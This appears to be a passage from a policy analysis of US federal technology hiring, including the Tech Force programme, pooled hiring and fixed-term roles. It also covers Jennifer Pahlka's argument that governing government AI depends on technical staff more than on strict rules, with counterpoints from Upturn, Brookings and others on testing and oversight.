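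Pahlka had wanted government to change faster, but she did not defend DOGE's methods. KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees 'Irresponsible Transformation.'* reports that she called DOGE's approach "very indiscriminate" and worried that it could harm people who depend on benefits such as Medicaid.

### The US Tech Force

On 15 December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program to bring in about 1,000 people, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025), most would start at GS-13 or GS-14, earning about $130,000 to $195,000, and OPM wanted all 1,000 by the end of March 2026.

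OPM finds and tests the applicants, and agencies choose, employ and pay them. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that agencies appoint them under Schedule A, an exception to competitive hiring that doesn't require rating or ranking applicants. Kupor also dropped the usual requirements for degrees and years of experience. He said he could pay a 22-year-old at the GS-15 level if they could perform at that level. Jack Cable's would-be managers did not have that freedom.

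Former members of the Digital Service found Tech Force familiar. Amy Paris, a former product manager there, called it "comical" that the government was replacing talented engineers with less experienced ones. A former recruiter for the service said it had looked for people with at least ten years' experience. Kupor replied that he did not "buy for a second" the case against early-career hires. The recruiter thought salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 would attract people with three to five years' experience, which suggests pay matters less for Tech Force than for programmes that need senior staff.

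Pahlka was more welcoming of Tech Force. In a written statement to FedScoop, she said it had "a different flavor than past efforts" because it put engineering ahead of product management and design, and that it would appeal to some people who had never considered public service. She said it had much the same purpose as those earlier efforts, which was to bring people into government who can understand and adapt the systems it runs on.

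Her statement is milder than her earlier writing would suggest. In 2024 she had asked agencies to prioritise product managers and others who could spot where AI would help. A former Biden White House official directly criticised Tech Force on those grounds, telling FedScoop that the programme put too much weight on engineers and neglected AI-enabling roles such as user researchers and content designers. Hiring more engineers will not necessarily help agencies work out what they want from AI if they still don't know.

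Hiring has run well behind the original target. FedScoop's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies* reports that OPM sent agencies the names of just over 700 candidates in the spring of 2026. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM says it will still reach 1,000.

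Some of the delay comes from steps that faster selection doesn't change. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that onboarding a recruit takes a long time even after selection. Pete Waterman, who directs a GSA programme that approves cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He spent time on administrative leave because of the post.

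Even so, Tech Force brought in about twice as many people in its first 11 months as the surge did in its first year. The two totals count different kinds of jobs, though, and Tech Force is recruiting into a government that has lost many of its technical staff. FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reports that Treasury alone has lost nearly 2,200 employees in IT management since January 2025, more than four times the number Tech Force has placed across the government. Treasury now relies heavily on the programme to find replacements.

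OPM wants agencies to recruit this way more often. In August 2026 it told them to make technology recruiting central to their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 percent of external hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Only about 7 percent of federal employees are under 30. The dismissals may make that goal harder to reach. Kupor and the transportation secretary promoted federal careers to Texas students in November, but Newhouse (2026), in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*, described the campaign as at odds with the mood of the people it was meant to attract.

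### Why pooled hiring often fails

OPM assesses Tech Force candidates once and puts them on a shared certificate, from which any participating agency can hire. Pahlka found that the surge's direct hire authority lacked this kind of pooling, so Tech Force is a test of her proposal.

Agencies that pool their hiring usually stop cooperating once they have a shared list of candidates. A former White House budget office official who promoted pooled hiring there described the problem in an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. Each agency interviews candidates and makes offers separately, at its own pace, and candidates drop off the list before anyone hires them. Some agencies find that their needs have changed by the time the list arrives, and others screen the candidates again.

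Many managers never learn that a suitable list exists. Most of the government's more than 200,000 hiring managers make very few hires, and the software they use to start a new announcement does not alert them to an existing list. Legal details add to the confusion, because veterans' preference applies differently to outside applicants and current employees, and a list drawn up for permanent jobs cannot easily be used for temporary ones.

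The Presidential Management Fellows programme, a long-running scheme for graduates that ended in 2025, shows how much talent federal hiring can waste. OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. LawAI reports that over the programme's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and long waits probably led some finalists to take other work.

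Pooling has also succeeded. It helped OPM and seven agencies hire about 5,000 people during the Biden administration's infrastructure programme, and the Agriculture Department hired 39 human resources specialists from one certificate. The former budget official credits firm demand and sustained attention from senior leaders, and recommends that agencies commit to funded posts before OPM advertises and then interview candidates on the same days. LawAI suggests a matching system like the one that assigns medical graduates to hospitals. Pahlka was right that the surge lacked a useful tool, but letting agencies pool candidates would not have been enough to make them hire from a shared list.

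The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Talent Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would support both pooling and expert review. Agencies could share certificates, set up teams to improve technology hiring, and have people who know the work write and run the assessments. OPM would have to provide an online platform where agencies share and rate these tests. Most of the other provisions are optional, and the bill includes no money, although the former budget official found that earlier hiring teams had failed for lack of funds and authority. The bill would also give agencies five years to stop relying on self-assessment, a practice that OPM says it has already ended.

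Representative Sara Jacobs, the bill's lead sponsor, argues that private employers hire faster and pay more, so she doesn't share Pahlka's view that pay is secondary. *Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill to Recruit Top AI Talent to Federal Government* (2025), from Jacobs' office, lists three organisations that endorse the bill. Neither Pahlka nor the Niskanen Center is among them, although the bill would write two methods Pahlka favours into law. A tracker at wtfvote.us shows no progress since the bill was referred to a House committee in December 2025. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse.

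### Whether fixed terms can build lasting skill

Technologists can build software in two years, but that is a short time to change how an agency works. Brookings argues that fixed-term hiring will not close the government's gap in technical talent, partly because employees who dislike a change can wait for the technologist to leave. It calls for more permanent posts and better career paths for technical staff.

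The Digital Corps placed its fellows in permanent federal jobs at the end of their two-year fellowships. Tech Force members can apply to stay, but the programme began without any such guarantee. LawAI proposes that people who complete a term be allowed to take a permanent job without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers already can, and that they keep this option for three years. In November 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw proposed a faster route to permanent jobs for technology fellows (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

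Pahlka helped create the best-known federal team of outside technologists, but she does not think outsiders are enough. She told KFF Health News that government had relied too much on bringing people in and had "underinvested in helping career civil servants" transform their own agencies. Tech Force recruits could pass on some of their skills if they worked closely with permanent staff. But OPM has told their teams to report directly to agency heads, and LawAI warns that this could cut them off from the colleagues who will have to maintain their work.

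## Why Pahlka says governing AI depends on technical staff

Pahlka's main writings on AI are her January 2024 Senate testimony and her essay *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, published that September. Both concern AI that government agencies use in their own work, such as processing benefit claims. The essay does not cover the regulation of private companies. In the testimony, Pahlka called limits on AI an important subject but said AI safety experts were better suited to discuss them.

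Pahlka argues that an agency's success with AI depends far more on its staff than on how strict its rules are. It needs people who understand the existing system, the aim of the policy and the technology. Without them, an agency under tight rules can still harm the public, for instance by buying a tool that meets every requirement but does not fit the problem. Nor will orders to adopt AI as fast as possible necessarily produce anything useful.

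Without technical staff, Pahlka expects AI rules to become stricter as they pass down the hierarchy, an effect called the "cascade of rigidity". An official who cannot tell a dangerous system from a harmless one will treat both as dangerous. She describes a policymaker on a health data programme who told researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any computer calculation. The ban did not last, but she fears many more like it.

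Pahlka summed up her argument for senators as "more people, less burden". She says the government needs staff who can tell a serious risk from a trivial one, and must give them the authority to act on what they know. It must also cut their paperwork, because an expert who spends the week seeking approvals adds little capacity.

### Security controls, envelopes and sandbags

Pahlka uses the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) as an example of a good law that agencies apply badly. She says the law offers about 300 security controls and developers should choose the ones their project needs, but agencies routinely make them implement all 300. Otherwise, every manager who approves a launch would have to trust a distant team's judgment about which controls to leave out, and compliance officers warn that after a breach only the missing controls will matter. The extra work can add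 months or years and takes time away from testing, which does more for security. Pahlka names no agency or project, so her example shows how a checklist can make software less safe but not how often that happens.

Her second example is the Postal Service, which has used machines to read addresses since the 1960s. Following the law professors Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley, Pahlka asked whether these machines fell under President Biden's executive order on AI. The order's safeguards included public consultation, studies of how a system affects different groups, a way to appeal and a right to opt out. It makes little sense to let people appeal a machine's reading of an envelope, and switching the machines off until the studies were finished would severely disrupt the mail. Consultation alone could take years. Pahlka says notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual federal procedure for consulting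 the public on new rules, takes four years on average.

The final White House guidance of 2024 probably did not require any of this for AI that reads addresses on envelopes. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the guidance's protections for individual rights covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with legally significant effects on people. Reading an address hardly fits that description. The White House budget office had also clarified that negative public feedback would not automatically end a project. But Pahlka worried about how cautious officials would read the rules. She told senators that the order itself struck "a reasonable balance" but that agencies might still apply it to harmless uses.

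The third example is about buying technology. Jez Humble, an early recruit to the government software team 18F, wanted to buy cloud computing, which lets customers rent computing power and pay only for what they use. The contracting officer could not invite bids without knowing how much Humble would need, and Humble could not know that in advance. After more than two hours, the officer said that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got the cloud services, but on much worse terms than a private company would have had. Pahlka expects this way of buying to suit AI even less, because agencies have to keep testing an AI system after they buy it, since its performance can change over time or from one hospital to another.

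Humble's case also shows the limits of hiring. He was the kind of expert Pahlka wants in government, but he spent most of his time there on administrative battles. Pahlka and Greenway wrote in December 2024 that the problem he faced had since eased, but they cited an estimate that the government still overpays for cloud services by $500 million a year. Providers give large discounts to customers who commit for three years or more, but the law generally stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not yet provided. Technical staff can point out the waste, but they need Congress to change the law.

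### Mandates and enablement

Pahlka calls removing such obstacles "enablement". She contrasts it with issuing mandates, which tell an agency what to do without helping it do it. When a congressional office asked her how to force an agency to perform better, she suggested asking what was stopping it. The agency turned out to have almost no freedom in how it spent its money. The staffers agreed that a working capital fund, which would give the agency some flexibility, was a good start.

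Under enablement, Congress would check an agency's results more and its procedures less. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged this idea in *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government*, a March 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler. He said results are hard to measure, so accountability for them turns back into accountability for process, even in successful private companies. Pahlka agreed that this happens, especially in government, but said agencies should change a target quickly once it stops being useful.

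Pahlka said in a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *State Capacity for the AI Era*, that legislators often agree on a programme's rules because they cannot agree on its goal. One legislator may want to keep people out of the emergency room while another wants to keep costs down. Without an agreed goal, Congress cannot hold an agency accountable for achieving it.

Extra capacity may also go to waste if agencies have the wrong incentives. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI tools could help agencies write better-looking justifications without making better decisions. He is writing about software, but an agency could misuse new staff in the same way.

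### Two services and a highway study

Pahlka compares two federal projects to show that people matter more than rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran a pilot of Direct File, an online tool for filing taxes. In a survey of users, 90 percent rated it excellent or above average, and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the IRS. The Education Department, by contrast, botched the launch of a new student financial aid form. It lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income from undocumented parents, and found them too late for some schools to offer aid before students had to enrol.

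Pahlka attributes the difference to staffing. The IRS assembled its own development team, which could build, test and revise quickly, while the student aid office relied on traditional contracts even though it had the flexibility to do otherwise. The office's unused flexibility supports her case because it suggests that loosening the rules is not enough.

But Pahlka picked the two projects after seeing how they turned out, and they differed in more than staffing. Direct File was a limited pilot, while the aid form had to work for students across the country. As far as she knew, neither project used AI. The Trump administration has since ended Direct File, even though it had a skilled team and satisfied users.

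Pahlka and Greenway also cite research by Zachary Liscow of Yale on state transportation departments, in which one more employee per thousand residents is associated with 26 percent lower highway costs per mile. They introduce this as a correlation but then write that the extra employment "reduces costs", which a correlation cannot establish. States with larger departments may also differ in terrain, wages or politics. The increase is also very large, equal to 10,000 more employees in a state of 10 million people. Still, their explanation is plausible, since understaffed departments hand projects to consultants, who often lack the knowledge or incentive to do them well.

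Agencies depend on contractors for AI too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors worked on 72 percent of agencies' fully deployed AI uses that had information on who developed them. An agency with no technical staff of its own would struggle to judge that work.

Pahlka herself points out that more money and people do not always help. When she began working on food aid in California, around 2012, the state had the second-lowest participation rate in the country. Maine had one of the highest and spent far less on its enrolment systems. California's generous budget had paid for an online application with 212 questions, too long to finish in a 30-minute session on a library computer.

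### The case for binding tests

Agencies with more discretion can also more easily hide harm or fail to notice it. Upturn (2023), a non-profit that works on technology and equity, urged the White House budget office to make agencies test their AI for discrimination. Under its proposal, an agency could skip the test only if a specific legal barrier kept it from collecting the necessary demographic data and it stated in writing that no other method would work.

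Upturn gives a reason to question Pahlka's trust in expert judgment. For almost any prediction task, developers can build several models that are equally accurate but treat groups of people differently. Developers who care only about accuracy may choose an unfair model without knowing that a fairer one would have worked just as well. Even skilled, well-meaning developers won't discover this unless someone compares the models. Upturn cites the IRS, which Pahlka praises for Direct File, as an example. Testing identified ways to reduce pronounced racial disparities in the models that select people for tax audits.

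Some people who are usually wary of regulation also demand firm rules. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability whenever agencies or their vendors use AI.

Pahlka agrees that government needs some constraints on AI and calls the safeguards in Biden's order thoughtful and desirable in the abstract, but she objects that they will work as "barricades". She cites a study of 25 agencies' plans for racial equity, in which 21 reported serious trouble getting the data they needed, largely because of earlier laws on privacy and paperwork. Upturn cites the same study but wants agencies to look for ways around the problem, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does when it estimates race from people's surnames and where they live.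 Making such estimates well takes statistical skill, so Upturn's remedy also depends on the staff Pahlka wants to hire.

Her other reply is that existing services already fail many people. She told senators that one in six decisions on eligibility for food aid is wrong, or 44 percent if procedural errors count, though she gave no source. Many other applicants are stuck in backlogs. Rules that delay a better system do harm these people, but a high error rate among human staff does not show that a model would make fewer mistakes or spread them more fairly. An agency would have to test the model to find out, which is what Upturn is asking for.

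The purpose of the AI also matters. Ramos (2026) reports in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because applying is so difficult. Yet a significant share of government AI looks for problems such as fraud and non-compliance. Pahlka's point about backlogs is a good reason to move quickly on tools that help people get an answer, but a much weaker reason to hurry with tools that pick people out for investigation.

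### Looser rules and fewer staff

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the Biden administration's guidance, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. Four months was too short to show whether the rules would become rigid, as Pahlka feared, or protect people, as Upturn hoped.

Brookings' figures show that agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023, about 2,100 in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025, so the rules do not appear to have halted AI adoption so far. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase, and the count leaves out any projects that cautious officials never started. Agencies also ignored many existing rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could confirm fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under key federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses. The cascade of rigidity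 would lead one to expect excessive compliance rather than these lapses, but a shortage of capable staff could explain both.

Analysts disagree about how much the 2025 guidance changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) described mostly continuity, because agencies still had to test and monitor "high-impact" systems and assess their effects. They now also had to disclose any waivers publicly. Langevin saw a larger shift. The new guidance dropped the right to opt out and the duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and it exempted small pilot projects from the full requirements. It also let agencies waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to their work.

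Agencies have used their discretion differently. Of the systems listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 that Brookings could match to 2025, 85 percent were still in the high-risk category. Agencies downgraded 32 others, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, they reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed systems from the category for the same reason, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept similar ones in.

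Brookings also found that for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, agencies had not provided some of the required information about how they were managing the risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply fully, so not every gap broke the rules. They may also have lacked the staff to fill those gaps. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and writes that it is now hard to tell how much AI expertise the government still has. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still working out how its AI oversight body should operate.

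Looser rules and fewer staff thus coincided with more AI use and incomplete records of its risks. This fits Pahlka's warning that an agency could "dive headlong into AI solutions" and still fail, although the lists do not show how well the systems work. Langevin likewise concludes that a compliance plan is only as strong as the people and resources behind it. But the episode also lends some support to Upturn's side, since outsiders know about the gaps only because a binding rule makes agencies publish the lists.

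In 2026, Pahlka was still worried about strict rules, telling ChinaTalk that governments might lock in restrictions before anyone understood what AI could do. Her example was a New York law that, as she described it, forbids changing a public employee's job because of AI, which she called "a terrible mistake". She also complained that government contracts had not caught up with the steep fall in the cost of writing software. She said all of this ultimately depends on whether the government has "a functioning workforce".

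She now also gives politics more weight. New Jersey runs its unemployment insurance under 7,119 pages of regulations. AI could draft much shorter regulations but cannot get them passed, so Pahlka called the political system "the binding constraint". She has since founded the Recoding America Fund to build support for changing that system, with goals that include civil service reform and simpler procedures. The fund had raised just under $40 million of a planned $120 million.

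### Overseeing the companies that build AI

Pahlka has said little about how government should oversee the companies that build the most advanced models. She told Cowen in 2025 that AI, unlike earlier transformative technologies, did not come out of government research, so the government doesn't "really even understand it". She said the relationship between the government and the companies still had to be worked out.

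Part of Pahlka's argument applies almost unchanged to AI regulation, because regulators also need to tell serious risks from trivial ones. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) calls for more AI expertise inside regulatory agencies. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states are passing AI laws without the expertise needed to carry them out.

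But finding the staff is much harder, because Pahlka's reasons for playing down pay do not apply to the specialists who test frontier models. In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a leading federal group for testing AI, had just over 20 staff. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of safety and security researchers.

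LawAI judged that paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably exceed the legal limits on federal pay. Many of these specialists also own shares or options in AI companies, which can create conflicts of interest. LawAI proposes a reserve of experts with security clearance whom the government could call up in a crisis. The reserve would help in an emergency but would not provide the permanent staff that Pahlka's approach needs.

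Hiring from the companies also risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns that this can happen when people move back and forth between industry and government, or when regulators start to see company staff as part of their own group. Giving experts wide discretion is therefore riskier at a regulator than at an agency choosing software for its own use.

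Pahlka's preference for capacity over mandates is the hardest part of her approach to apply to AI. An agency can inspect the systems it runs, but a regulator may know only what a company chooses to reveal about an unreleased model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes something close to her approach for frontier AI. It recommends avoiding overregulation for now and building up the government's ability to regulate well later. Yet it also calls for reporting requirements for companies, legal powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers as soon as possible. Without such mandates, even a well-staffed regulator could lack the information it needs to judge the risks.
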